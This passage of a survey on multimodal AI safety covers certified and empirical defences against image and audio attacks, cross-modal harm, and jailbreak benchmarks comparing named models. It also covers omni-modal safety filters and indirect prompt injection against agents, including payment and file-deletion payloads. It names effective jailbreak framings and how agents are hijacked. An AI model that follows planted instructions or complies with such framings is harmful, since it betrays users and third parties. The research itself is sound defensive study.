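R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, this gives

R = 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.32

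The proof is based on the worst classifier that would still give these probabilities. With two classes, a change of length d can lower the probability of the original verdict to no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − d/σ). At d = 0.32, this limit is Φ(1.28 − 1.28), or 50%, the point at which the verdict could flip. The result doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so it holds for a neural network of any size. Cohen and colleagues also proved that these probabilities alone can't support a larger guarantee.

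The guaranteed radius is very small for an image. A change of 8/255 to every value in the picture has a length of

8/255 × √150,528 ≈ 12

which is 38 times the radius. A length of 0.32 allows a change of 8/255 to only about 100 of the 150,528 values. If the change is spread over all of them, each can move by about a fifth of one brightness step. To guarantee a radius of 12 with the same probabilities, σ would have to be about 9.5, or more than nine times the full brightness range, and nothing would be left of the picture.

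Adding more noise enlarges the radius but lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on ImageNet, a standard test in which a classifier sorts photographs into 1,000 categories.

| Radius | Accuracy guaranteed within the radius | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Later work reviewed in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) suggests that this trade-off is inherent to the method. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls smoothing the strongest way to obtain a guarantee and slowness its main weakness. The defender has to estimate p₁ by classifying noisy copies of the input. Even if 1,000 copies all get the same verdict, the defender can be 99.9% confident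 only that p₁ is above 99.3%, which gives a radius of 0.62 for σ = 0.25.

The guarantee also applies to a choice between fixed categories, so it suits a filter that labels an image "safe" or "unsafe" better than a main model that writes long answers. But running a filter 1,000 times per image would cost far more than most services could accept. Checking one frame per second of an hour-long video would take 3.6 million runs.

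### Input purification

Purification is meant to destroy the perturbation before the model processes the input. A service can add random noise, for example, or have an image generator redraw the picture. Purification doesn't require retraining the model, and adding noise takes almost no compute.

Malik and colleagues found that adding noise once to each image raised the unprotected model's accuracy under attack from near zero to about the level of the hardened models, and hardly affected accuracy on unaltered images. To explain this, they measured how similar the encoder's output for an attacked image was to its output for the original, on a scale where 1 means the two outputs point in the same direction. Noise raised the similarity from 0.53 to 0.71. The attacker's change depends on many small values in combination, so noise disrupts it more than it disrupts the picture's content. The hardened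 model's similarity was already about 0.95, which left little for noise to correct.

Unlike smoothing, this method doesn't take a vote over many copies, and it gives no guarantee. It still helped when the attacker knew about the noise and tried to compute images that would survive it. But Malik and colleagues say it doesn't protect against attackers who know every detail of the defence and can adapt to it. Warning the model in its prompt that an image might be altered helped much less, and made little difference under the strongest attack unless the model already had a hardened encoder.

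Purification could also weaken refusal, a side effect these tests didn't measure. Song and colleagues found that somewhat blurred text can do this, so a service that adds noise to images or compresses them should check that it isn't weakening refusal too.

For audio, Feng and colleagues describe similar defences that add noise to the recording, and one that alters selected frequency bands to activate the model's safety behaviour. They report that such methods can improve robustness with limited harm to ordinary use, but they didn't test any themselves.

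### Disrupting harmful representations

The defences so far are meant to make the model read the input correctly. Another approach is to assume that some attacks will get through and train the model so that it can't continue once its activations start to represent harmful content. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) describes the best-known version, which uses two sets of training examples. On harmful examples, training pushes the activations away from those that would normally lead to a harmful answer. On ordinary examples, it keeps them close to their original values to preserve the model's abilities.

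Circuit breakers are attractive for multimodal models because they don't need to anticipate every way of altering an input. Different attacks may still have to produce similar harmful activations to get a harmful answer. The developers tested the defence on a 7-billion-parameter model, using 133 harmful requests and images computed with full access to the model. They report that the model complied with far fewer requests and kept its general abilities. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (2024) reports that circuit breakers trained only on text can also protect against altered images.

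*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) re-tested this defence the following month on two text models, using attacks that change the vectors representing the tokens. In the original evaluation, such attacks had succeeded 15.7% and 9.6% of the time. A few simple improvements to the attack raised the success rate to 100% on both models.

An outsider can't change these vectors in a closed model, so the re-test is mainly a warning for models with public weights. But it is more relevant to images than to text, because an image can produce continuously varying vectors, while a typed prompt can only select them from a fixed list. The encoder and adapter still limit which combinations an attacker can reach, so the protection against image attacks is probably somewhere between the original results and the complete failure in the re-test.

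Defences for audio models also act on activations, often without retraining. Feng and colleagues describe SARSteer, which shifts the activations towards refusal as the model runs, and SPIRIT, which finds the neurons most sensitive to attacks and replaces or silences their activations. Both need access to the model's internals. Pushing every input towards refusal could easily make the model refuse harmless requests, as safety instructions in the prompt can, so a provider would also have to measure how often this happens.

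## Harmful meaning that arises from text, image and sound together

An ordinary image and a harmless question can combine into a harmful request, even without a computed perturbation. For example, a user might upload a photograph of another person's front door and ask, "How do I open this?" The user would be asking for help getting into someone else's house, though it would be harmless to ask the same question about a jar of jam or to ask about the door's paint.

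In cross-modal harm, each part of the input is harmless alone and the combination is not. Sound can contribute in the same way. "Where was this recorded?" is an ordinary question about birdsong, but next to a stranger's private phone call it may be an attempt to find out where she lives. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) writes the case of text and image as

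SₜSᵢ → U

meaning that a safe text and a safe image give an unsafe whole. The problem resembles a harmful request spread over many passages, except that the parts may go to different filters.

Sometimes the text and image together still leave the user's intent unclear. The person at the door may be a tenant who has lost her key, and the photograph may not show whose door it is. Even a filter that combined text and image perfectly would miss some burglars or refuse some tenants.

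### Why a filter for each modality misses it

Separate filters for text and images fail for the same reason as a filter that checks a document one piece at a time: each check covers only part of the input, and the harm comes from the combination. Flagging "How do I open this?" would also block the question about the jam, and flagging photographs of front doors would block the question about paint.

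Adding the two filters' scores would solve this one case, but it doesn't work in general. Take a second question, "How many of these can I take at once?", and a second photograph, of a bottle of painkillers. That pair also calls for caution. If the photographs change places, asking how to open the bottle is harmless, and asking how many doors one can take is nonsense. Let a and b be the text filter's scores for the two questions, c and d the image filter's scores for the door and the bottle, and T the threshold. The service needs

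a + c > T and b + d > T, but a + d ≤ T and b + c ≤ T

Adding the first two conditions makes a + b + c + d greater than 2T, and adding the other two makes it at most 2T. No scores can satisfy all four, however well the developers train the two filters, so some part of the system has to process the text and the image together.

A filter can pass a test of whether it judges image and text together without doing so. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) describes two ways this happens. If each photograph in the test always has the same label, whatever request accompanies it, the filter can get every answer right from the photographs alone. If the harmful and harmless requests share the same photographs, the filter can get every answer right from the text alone.

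The paper pairs a safe scene and a hazardous scene each with a request to describe and a request to act, so that only the request to act in the hazardous scene is unsafe. A rule based only on the image gives both requests about the hazardous scene the same score, so it can rank the unsafe one first at most half the time. A probe with access to both the image and the request ranked it first in 95.8% of groups. The model's activations therefore contained the combined meaning, but this doesn't mean that the model would have refused.

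### Does refusal carry over from text?

Safety training has relied mainly on text, so a model may be less likely to refuse a request in another modality. For example, *UniSAFE* (2026) suggests that a model may screen harmful words less strictly in an image than in typed text.

The most direct test is to give models the same request both typed and in an image. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 16 models. It combined 272 harmful aims with six styles of wording, five kinds of accompanying image, and instructions that were either typed or in an image, which made 16,320 requests per model. Typed instructions succeeded 50.7% of the time and those in images 40.6%. Excluding requests that the models misunderstood changed these rates only to 50.9% and 42.3%, so poor reading explains little of the difference. On average, the models refused instructions in images more often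 than typed ones, which is evidence against the explanation.

Some models are still much weaker against pictures of text. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (Yeon, Ha and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small model from 2023. Direct harmful requests succeeded 38% of the time, while an attack that puts the forbidden text in a picture succeeded 84% of the time. The attack also changes the wording, so the picture may not account for the whole rise.

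Filters provide further evidence that knowledge about harm carries over between modalities. In *OMNIGUARD*, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained each version of a filter on three of four modalities and tested it on the one left out. The table compares the F1 scores of these versions with those of versions trained on the tested modality.

| Modality tested | Trained on it | Not trained on it |
|---|---|---|
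| Text | 88.1 | 84.7 |
| Images | 78.3 | 76.8 |
| Video | 78.9 | 76.6 |
| Audio | 64.6 | 65.1 |

In a separate comparison, the starting model scored only about 56 on images. Most of the gain on images therefore seems to have come from safety examples in other modalities. But classifying harm is a different task from refusing harmful requests, and the starting model had already learned to process all four modalities together.

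These results suggest that safety training carries over fairly well when the harmful request is complete in the new modality, though much less well in some models than in others. There is less reason to expect it to carry over to cross-modal harm, because training a model to refuse harmful text does not teach it to refuse a question like "How do I open this?", which is harmful only in combination with an image or sound.

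### How much models differ, and why

Average attack success in MMJailBench ranged from 2.17% for GPT-5 to 78.38% for GLM-4.6V. The table shows seven of the models. Each of the last three columns gives the gap, in percentage points, between the most and least successful versions when the researchers varied one factor.

| Model | Average success, % | Gap by style of wording | Gap by kind of image | Gap between typed and pictured instructions |
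|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.2 | 8.8 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.0 | 32.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 19.8 | 15.6 | 6.5 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.5 | 59.7 | 7.8 | 34.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.8 | 44.3 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.5 | 90.8 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| GLM-4.6V | 78.4 | 62.6 | 11.3 | 1.5 |

The wording of a request mattered most for all seven models. Presenting it as a story, an academic analysis or a form to fill in generally worked better than imitating system instructions. The subject also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave harmful answers to 15% of requests about cybercrime but only 2% of those about violence.

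GPT-5 also served as the judge, so its own very low score calls for some caution. A model that considers an answer harmless enough to give may also judge it harmless. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) used human raters and found Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly safer than GPT-5. Attacks succeeded 11.3% of the time on Claude and 14.7% on GPT-5, although this test counted even mildly harmful answers as successes.

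### Where adding an image raises the risk

Wang and colleagues also compared requests with no image, with a meaningless or irrelevant one, and with one that gave the request a context.

| Image beside the request | Attack success rate, % | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | – |
| Nature photograph | 35.5 | +0.7 |
| Random noise | 35.5 | +0.8 |
| Blank | 37.0 | +2.2 |
| Dangerous context | 43.2 | +8.5 |
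| Professional role | 43.6 | +8.8 |
| Scene related to the task | 44.9 | +10.1 |
| Identity credential | 45.2 | +10.5 |
| Authorisation document | 47.7 | +13.0 |

Whether the model refuses depends on what the image shows and hardly at all on whether an image is present. The most effective images made the user seem entitled to ask, which the model had no way to check. The experiment didn't test the same claim of authority as typed text, so it doesn't show whether a pictured document is more persuasive than a written excuse. The requests also state the harmful aim outright, so the images show how context weakens refusal, which is a different problem from cross-modal harm.

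The researchers looked for an explanation in the activations of one model, Gemma 3 12B. The activations for authorisation documents and for dangerous scenes differed more in the later layers. At the layer where they differed most, the model's attention to the words naming the harm was lower when the input included an authorisation document. This fits the idea that a document makes the harm less prominent, but a correlation in one model doesn't establish the cause.

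Ford and colleagues found that images did not generally increase risk. Their red-teamers wrote 363 attack scenarios, each in a text-only version and a version with an image, and professionals translated them into Mexican Spanish. Nine native speakers of each language rated the answers. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

| Model | English, text only | English, with image | Spanish, text only | Spanish, with image |
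|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.6 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| GPT-5 | 17.7 | 18.6 | 10.5 | 12.0 |
| Pixtral Large | 55.4 | 45.5 | 33.3 | 30.7 |
| Qwen Omni | 30.5 | 31.9 | 36.4 | 34.8 |

In Ford and colleagues' scenarios, attacks succeeded 26.0% of the time overall with text alone and 24.4% with an image. This is compatible with MMJailBench, which kept the request and added a supporting image. Ford and colleagues' text-only version was already a complete attack, and the image version often moved part of it into the picture. Adding supporting evidence to a request raises the risk, but moving the same attack into an image generally doesn't.

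The odds of success were 55% lower in Spanish than in English for role-play attacks, but 58% higher for attacks that paired a harmful image with a harmless caption. Ford and colleagues conclude that verbal and visual attacks exploit separate mechanisms, and that safety training is tuned to English rhetoric. The role-play result does not fit the second conclusion, because training that recognises verbal tricks mainly in English should make them fail more often in English, and they succeeded more often. The tricks may be less persuasive in translation. The image result rests on only 63 of the 363 scenarios.

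The change in ranking matters more to providers, because it means they can't use English results to choose the safest model for Spanish speakers. Pixtral Large was the most vulnerable model in English, while Qwen Omni was the most vulnerable in Spanish. Stricter raters in one language can't easily explain this, because the success rate fell for one model and rose for the other.

The study also compares these models with their predecessors. It reports that Pixtral's rate fell from 62% to 41%, but the newer figure includes Spanish, and the rate in English alone was 50%. English text attacks succeeded less often against GPT-5 than against GPT-4o (18% versus 30%), but attacks with images succeeded more often (19% versus 8%).

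### Using an image tool before the request

Some models can work on an image step by step, for example by using a tool to mark or crop part of it. Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety*, tested how this affects refusal. The model first solved a harmless visual problem with an image tool, then received a harmful request containing text and an image. On Qwen3-VL-235B, the attack success rate fell from 36.1% to 23.8%.

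The rate fell on all seven models tested, by 17% to 52% of its original value. The reduction depended on using the tool and receiving an image back, but little on what the image showed. On Qwen3-VL-235B, the rate was 24.8% with a harmless picture, 26.2% with an unsafe-looking one and 25.7% with a blank or noisy one. A previous exchange in text alone left it at 36% to 38%.

In a smaller Qwen model, the researchers calculated the direction in the activations that separated safe answers from unsafe ones. Moving the activations towards the safe side when the model answered without the tool lowered the attack success rate from 36.6% to 23.8%, about as much as using the tool did. Moving them the opposite way after tool use restored part of the vulnerability. This is fairly good evidence that tool use shifts the model towards refusal.

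Using this as a defence would be premature. The test had only 202 requests, and its main results don't show whether the models also refused harmless requests more often. The attacker had no chance to adapt. Tool use that is part of the harmful task may instead make refusals less likely, as in the agents described earlier, which refused more often after a reminder of the original request.

### Filters that accept every modality

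An omni-modal filter takes the whole input and gives one verdict, so it can in principle detect cross-modal harm. Two recent families of such filters, OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni, are based on the 3 and 7 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Omni, an omni-modal model with public weights. Both write an explanation along with the verdict.

To train the OmniGuard filter, Zhu and colleagues collected more than 210,000 examples of text, images, video, audio and text-image pairs, labeled safe or unsafe. Larger models then wrote an explanation for each label, with different models handling text, pictures and sound. The team trained the filter to predict the label, the category of harm and the explanation.

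Compared with training on labels alone, training on explanations raised F1 by only 1 to 2 points within each modality. Explanations mattered more for combined inputs. On tests of text with video and text with audio, the filter did worse than the original model when trained on labels alone, but better than it when explanations were added. The developers acknowledge that writing explanations slows the filter down.

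Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardReasoner-Omni*, used 181,000 examples and added a second stage of training by reinforcement learning. They kept only examples on which the filter sometimes gave the right verdict and sometimes the wrong one. The filter judged both the user's request and the model's answer, and received a reward of

reward = ½ (request judged correctly) + ½ (answer judged correctly) − penalty for length

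The penalty applied only when both verdicts were correct, so the filter could still reason at length about hard cases. The average output length fell from 280 to 177 tokens, and accuracy rose slightly.

The larger version scored an average F1 of 82 on text, 92 on images, 81 on video and 86 on audio, but its scores varied widely between datasets. On audio, it scored 99.95 on a collection of spoken jailbreaks but 45 on MuTox, a collection of toxic speech, although its training data included examples from both. The developers say their data contains few combinations of more than two modalities.

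Developers can train the main model in a similar way. *SafeGRPO* (2025) trains a model to describe the image, judge the image and the text separately, and then judge whether their combination could be harmful. Only the last judgment determines whether the model refuses. In the front-door example, it could rate both the image and the text as safe and still refuse.

### Comparing predictions from each part

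FlowGuard, by Yeon and colleagues, uses a different signal. It compares what the main model predicts from the text alone, from the image alone and from both. Each prediction is a list of probabilities for the first token of the answer. Call these lists Pₜ for the text, Pᵥ for the image with a neutral request to describe it, and P for both together. FlowGuard calculates four numbers:

- image influence = D(P ‖ Pₜ)
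- text influence = D(P ‖ Pᵥ)
- agreement = 1 − JSD(Pₜ, Pᵥ)
- gain in certainty = (H(Pₜ) + H(Pᵥ)) / 2 − H(P)

D measures how far one list of probabilities departs from another. JSD is a symmetrical version of D that runs from 0 to 1, and H measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose the text alone leaves eight equally likely first tokens, and so does the image alone. Each then has an uncertainty of 3 bits. If the two together leave only two equally likely tokens, the uncertainty falls to 1 bit, and the gain in certainty is 3 − 1 = 2 bits. If the two together leave 16 equally likely tokens, the gain is 3 − 4 = −1 bit, a sign that the parts don't fit together normally.

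The detector learned the usual range of these numbers from 10,000 harmless questions about pictures, without any examples of attacks. It flags inputs outside this range. On one set of requests to LLaVA-1.5-7B, it cut the success rates of three attacks that combine text and images from 87–96% to 8–9%. Many-shot jailbreaking, which uses only text, still succeeded 14% of the time.

FlowGuard cut the success rate of direct requests from 37% to 3% on a benchmark designed to contain natural cross-modal harm, but it is not obvious why. A photograph of a door clarifies the question "How do I open this?" just as a photograph of a jar does, so the combination should look normal. The harmful requests may have differed in other ways from the simple picture questions that FlowGuard learned from. Testing it on harmless requests for practical advice about what a photograph shows would help to determine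 whether they did.

FlowGuard took about 1.3 seconds per request, compared with 2.3 for Llama Guard 4, a separate filter. FlowGuard needs the probabilities of possible next tokens but not the model's weights, so an outside company can use it if the provider shares those probabilities. It has not been extended to multi-turn conversations or to several images at once.

The researchers also tested attackers who knew about the defence. Those who tried to keep the four numbers normal could avoid detection or obtain harmful answers, but could not reliably do both. In another test, attackers altered both the text and the image to push the model towards the same compliant opening. They succeeded 86% of the time without FlowGuard and 11% with it. The main weakness is a false positive rate of 2.4%, which is far too high for blocking requests in a large service.

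### Fifteen models on 184,000 samples

*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of omni-modal filters. It has 183,977 samples from 37 sources, grouped into five modules and including 22 kinds of jailbreak. It tests eight dedicated filters and seven general models asked to classify the inputs.

| Module | Average result for the 15 models |
|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful requests | from 39% to 91% caught, on sets with only harmful requests |
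| Jailbreaks | from 41% to 92% caught, depending on the set |
| Ordinary harmless requests | 83% to 90% passed |
| Harmless media with suspicious wording | 46% wrongly flagged with images, 29% with audio, 39% with video |
| Blank inputs | 17% wrongly flagged for text, 26% for images, 23% for audio, 8% for video |

SIUO, a set of 150 cases in which a text and an image are each safe alone but harmful together, has the lowest figure for ordinary harmful requests, at 39%. The lowest figure for jailbreaks is for text in ciphers.

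The next table gives nine of the models' scores on each module, out of 100. The overall score is the cube root of safety × usefulness × reliability. Safety is the average of the two columns for harmful inputs, usefulness is the score for ordinary harmless requests, and reliability is the average of the last two modules.

| Model | Ordinary harm | Jailbreaks | Harmless requests | Suspicious wording | Blank inputs | Overall |
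|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 86 | 85 | 99 | 85 | 100 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89 | 88 | 93 | 63 | 100 | 88 |
| OmniGuard-7B | 74 | 61 | 97 | 96 | 100 | 86 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, trained as a filter | 85 | 89 | 95 | 65 | 87 | 86 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 79 | 68 | 94 | 82 | 95 | 85 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 90 | 80 | 74 | 50 | 100 | 78 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 62 | 33 | 99 | 93 | 98 | 77 |
| MultiGuard | 72 | 95 | 96 | 30 | 23 | 60 |
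| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 84 | 77 | 35 | 12 | 13 | 32 |

The two best performers were general models with no special training as filters. GuardReasoner-Omni caught the most ordinary harm and MultiGuard caught the most jailbreaks, so both would have ranked near the top on harmful inputs alone, but each did badly on at least one test with harmless inputs.

### Verdicts on blank images and silence

The blank-input test shows whether a filter's verdict depends on the content at all. The researchers replaced harmful text with a repeated meaningless word, images with white rectangles, recordings with silence and videos with blank clips, all of the original size or length. A filter that responds to harmful content should stop flagging these inputs. The table shows the share that some models flagged before and after the replacement. Each figure is an average across the two source collections for that modality,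 weighted by their size.

| Model | Input | Harmful originals flagged | Blank versions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | images | 87% | 0% |
| MultiGuard | images | 83% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | images | 91% | 99% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | audio | 39% | 0% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5, trained as a filter | audio | 80% | 96% |

MultiGuard's 83% looks like good detection until the images are removed, when it barely changes. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B flagged blank images more often than harmful ones.

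MiniCPM's results show how training can cause the fault. Wang and colleagues trained it on filter data, which doubled the share of harmful recordings it caught but also led it to flag almost every silent recording. It still passed 99% of ordinary harmless speech. A likely reason it flagged silent recordings is that all the harmless recordings in its training data came from one collection. The filter may have learned to recognise that collection and to treat any other recording as harmful.

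### Harmless pictures with suspicious wording

Multimodal jailbreaks often use similar phrases, such as a request for detailed steps for an activity shown in a picture. To test whether filters respond to the phrasing alone, the researchers paired such phrases with harmless pictures, recordings and videos from general tests. OmniGuard-7B wrongly flagged 3% of the pictures, Gemini 2.5 Flash 37% and GuardReasoner-Omni-7B 74%. When the same collection of pictures was shown with its original questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 2% and GuardReasoner-Omni-7B 21%.

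A filter like this can score well on jailbreaks without understanding the image, because the wording reveals the answer. An attacker could avoid detection by rewording the request, while the filter would block people who innocently ask for instructions about a picture. Training made this worse, raising Qwen3-Omni-30B's jailbreak score from 68 to 89 but lowering its score for suspicious wording from 82 to 65.

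The two reliability tests also help interpret the results for cross-modal harm. GuardReasoner-Omni-7B had the highest recall on SIUO, at 73%, but it flagged so many harmless pictures that some of these catches may be accidental. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B caught 69% but flagged 93% of ordinary questions about images. Gemini 2.5 Flash's 71% is more convincing because the model flagged only 2% of those questions. OmniGuard-7B, which was very reliable on harmless inputs, caught only 8% of SIUO. Filters can therefore detect cross-modal harm, but training one to explain its verdicts doesn't guarantee that it will.

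### Video and unfamiliar data

Harmful requests were hardest to catch as video alone. On one set of requests, the 15 models caught an average of 86% as text, 89% as images and 90% as audio, but the 13 that accept video caught only 42% as video alone. Adding text raised this to 76%, and adding both text and sound raised it to 93%, which suggests that the filters rely heavily on text and sound.

GuardReasoner-Omni-7B caught 100% of the harmful requests in Video-SafetyBench, another video collection, but only 8% of these videos. Its current training set includes samples from Video-SafetyBench, although the version tested here may have been an earlier one. A filter's high score on a familiar collection can be a poor guide to how it will handle new videos.

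All these results are only as reliable as their labels. Where a source had no suitable label, language models assigned one, often from a caption or transcript that may have left out the detail that mattered. The four best filters were 90% accurate on crime and fraud but only 55% accurate on sensitive topics such as politics, where people also disagree about many cases.

Harmful samples make up 78% of the benchmark, a far higher share than in real traffic. Even MiMo-V2.5, the best model overall, wrongly flagged about 1.5% of ordinary harmless requests, which would be too many for a filter that blocks requests.

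## Agents that read untrusted pages, screenshots and video

Unlike someone who uploads a recorded lecture, someone who sends an agent to do research doesn't know even roughly what is in the context window. Suppose a user asks an agent, in 50 tokens, to find the best office chairs, and the agent opens 200 web pages of 4,000 tokens each. The context then holds about 800,000 tokens, of which the user wrote 0.006%. Shops, reviewers, advertisers and commenters wrote the rest. An agent that uses a browser may also receive screenshots and video, so a planted instruction can arrive in a picture or soundtrack.

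Agents also have tools, so an agent that follows a planted instruction may send an email or make a payment, whereas a chatbot would give a bad answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction to forward a month of messages. An attacker can send it to a thousand inboxes without picking a victim, because the same email can compromise any agent that summarises it.

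### The chance of at least one success

Suppose that each hostile page has a 1% chance of making the agent follow its instruction. If the chances are independent, an agent that reads 200 such pages follows at least one of them with a probability of

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Cutting the chance per page to 0.1% would lower the result to 18%.

Independence is a strong assumption, because many hostile pages have the same wording. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the planted instructions they collected. Suppose a model always obeys 1% of templates and never obeys the others. If all 200 pages use the same template, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 1%. If the pages use 54 different templates, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or 42%.

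Tests with repeated attempts also show that attempts are not independent. The news site VentureBeat reports that a single attempt on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, succeeded 17.8% of the time, and that 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 78.6% by the eighth. Repeated attempts share the same model, task and often general approach, so if one fails, the next is more likely to fail too.

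Dependence can also increase the user's risk. An attacker can test many versions of an injection on their own copy of an agent and then put the best one on all 200 pages, which makes the 1% figure too low. An agent may also stay compromised long after it has closed the page if it stores a summary of its history for later tasks. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan point out that when an agent summarises its history to save space, the summary can include the injection.

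### How common planted instructions are

Hostile pages are rare, although the calculation above starts with 200 of them. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses, archived in October 2025, for nearly 4,000 suspicious phrases and then checked the matches. They confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. An agent that opened 200 of these addresses at random would find a planted instruction in about one task in 620. If it had a 1% chance of obeying the instruction, it would do so in about one task in 62,000. On a service that ran a million such tasks a day, about 16 attacks a day would still succeed.

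The search could find only instructions with familiar wording, so the true number is higher. But many of these instructions aren't meant to harm the user. In a slightly larger collection of about 15,400 instructions, about 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to identify AI visitors, and 1,500 to influence somebody's reputation. Site operators had placed 81% of the instructions found in the main search, more than half of them in HTTP headers. These are technical fields sent with a page, and an agent may never pass them to its model.

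The format in which an agent receives a page affects the risk. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials with 13 models and four page formats. When the page came as plain text, the models followed up to 8% of the planted instructions, and the smaller models did worst. When the format preserved the page's structure, they followed between 0.2% and 1.1%. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, and converting the page to plain text removes the signs that they were hidden. A screenshot would leave out most of the instructions, but not those in visible text or pictures.

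Google scanned several monthly snapshots of the same public archive, each with 2 to 3 billion pages. In April 2026 it reported that detections in the malicious category had risen 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. One three-month change is weak evidence of a lasting trend, though four such increases in a row would triple the number in a year. Google published no counts, so the rise may have started from a small number.

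Most of the planted instructions Google found were unsophisticated, such as pranks, attempts to make AI assistants promote a business, and attempts to keep agents away. A smaller number of pages had instructions meant to steal data or delete files. Google searched for known phrases, had Gemini classify the matches, and then had people review the results. Most of the initial matches were research papers and security articles that only quoted planted instructions. A live filter can't wait for human review, so it is likely to raise many false alarms when agents read about computer security.

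The security company Forcepoint published its own findings the same week. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes one page with complete instructions for making a $5,000 payment and another with a command to delete files. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint thought the reuse of templates across several domains suggested organised tooling.

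Averages over the whole web understate the risk when attackers can choose what an agent finds. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported on two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler, in which attackers pushed their pages up the search results. One page, disguised as software documentation, contained instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. Zscaler tested its own agent on the page with 26 models, and the agent made the payment with four of them. A month later, Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported that criminals were developing tools for attacks on agents.

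### What developers' tests found

Developers test their agents against much stronger attacks than most found on the web. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. Its results for Fable 5.1 cover coding agents, computer-use agents, which operate a screen, and browser agents. For coding and computer use, the security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker that had trained on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. The browser test used prepared attacks, which the agent received through screenshots or page text, with 10 attempts per scenario.

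In all three settings, the safeguards include probes that check tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. The browser safeguards also include a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Setting | Model | Attempts, safeguards off | Scenarios, safeguards off | Attempts, safeguards on | Scenarios, safeguards on |
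|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 38 of 40 | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Coding | Opus 5 | 90.9% | 40 of 40 | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Coding | Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 36 of 40 | 15.8% | 35 of 40 |
| Computer use | Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 0.18% | 1 of 14 |
| Computer use | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4 of 14 | 1.46% | 4 of 14 |
| Browser | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
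| Browser | Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Browser | Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The attempts in these results were also not independent, because some scenarios were much more vulnerable than others. At Fable 5.1's browser rate of 2.64%, ten independent attempts on each scenario would have broken about 26 of the 110 scenarios, but only 10 broke.

In the coding test, the safeguards stopped most attempts, but the attacker could still break almost as many scenarios. Anthropic considers this attacker unrealistically strong, since real attackers seldom know the exact task and risk detection if they keep trying. The measured success rate also depends heavily on the attacker. An earlier, less trained version of this attacker succeeded in only 9.3% of attempts on Fable 5.1.

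Fable 5.1 did not answer every request in the coding test. When Anthropic's filter for cyberattack requests intervenes, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened with about 64% of requests. Every successful attack was on the older model, and none were among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. The filter, which is meant to stop misuse by users, may therefore have weakened protection against third parties. But the attacks that triggered it may also have been the most effective ones, whichever model answered.

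The browser result with safeguards on is excellent, but it doesn't show that browser agents are immune. Anthropic developed the attacks against Opus 4.7 and reused them on the newer models, so the attackers could not adapt to the safeguards. Even if the 110 scenarios were a random sample, a result of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to 2.7% of scenarios. In an earlier Anthropic browser test with an adaptive attacker and 100 attempts per environment, improved safeguards cut the attack success rate on Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. None of these tests used video.

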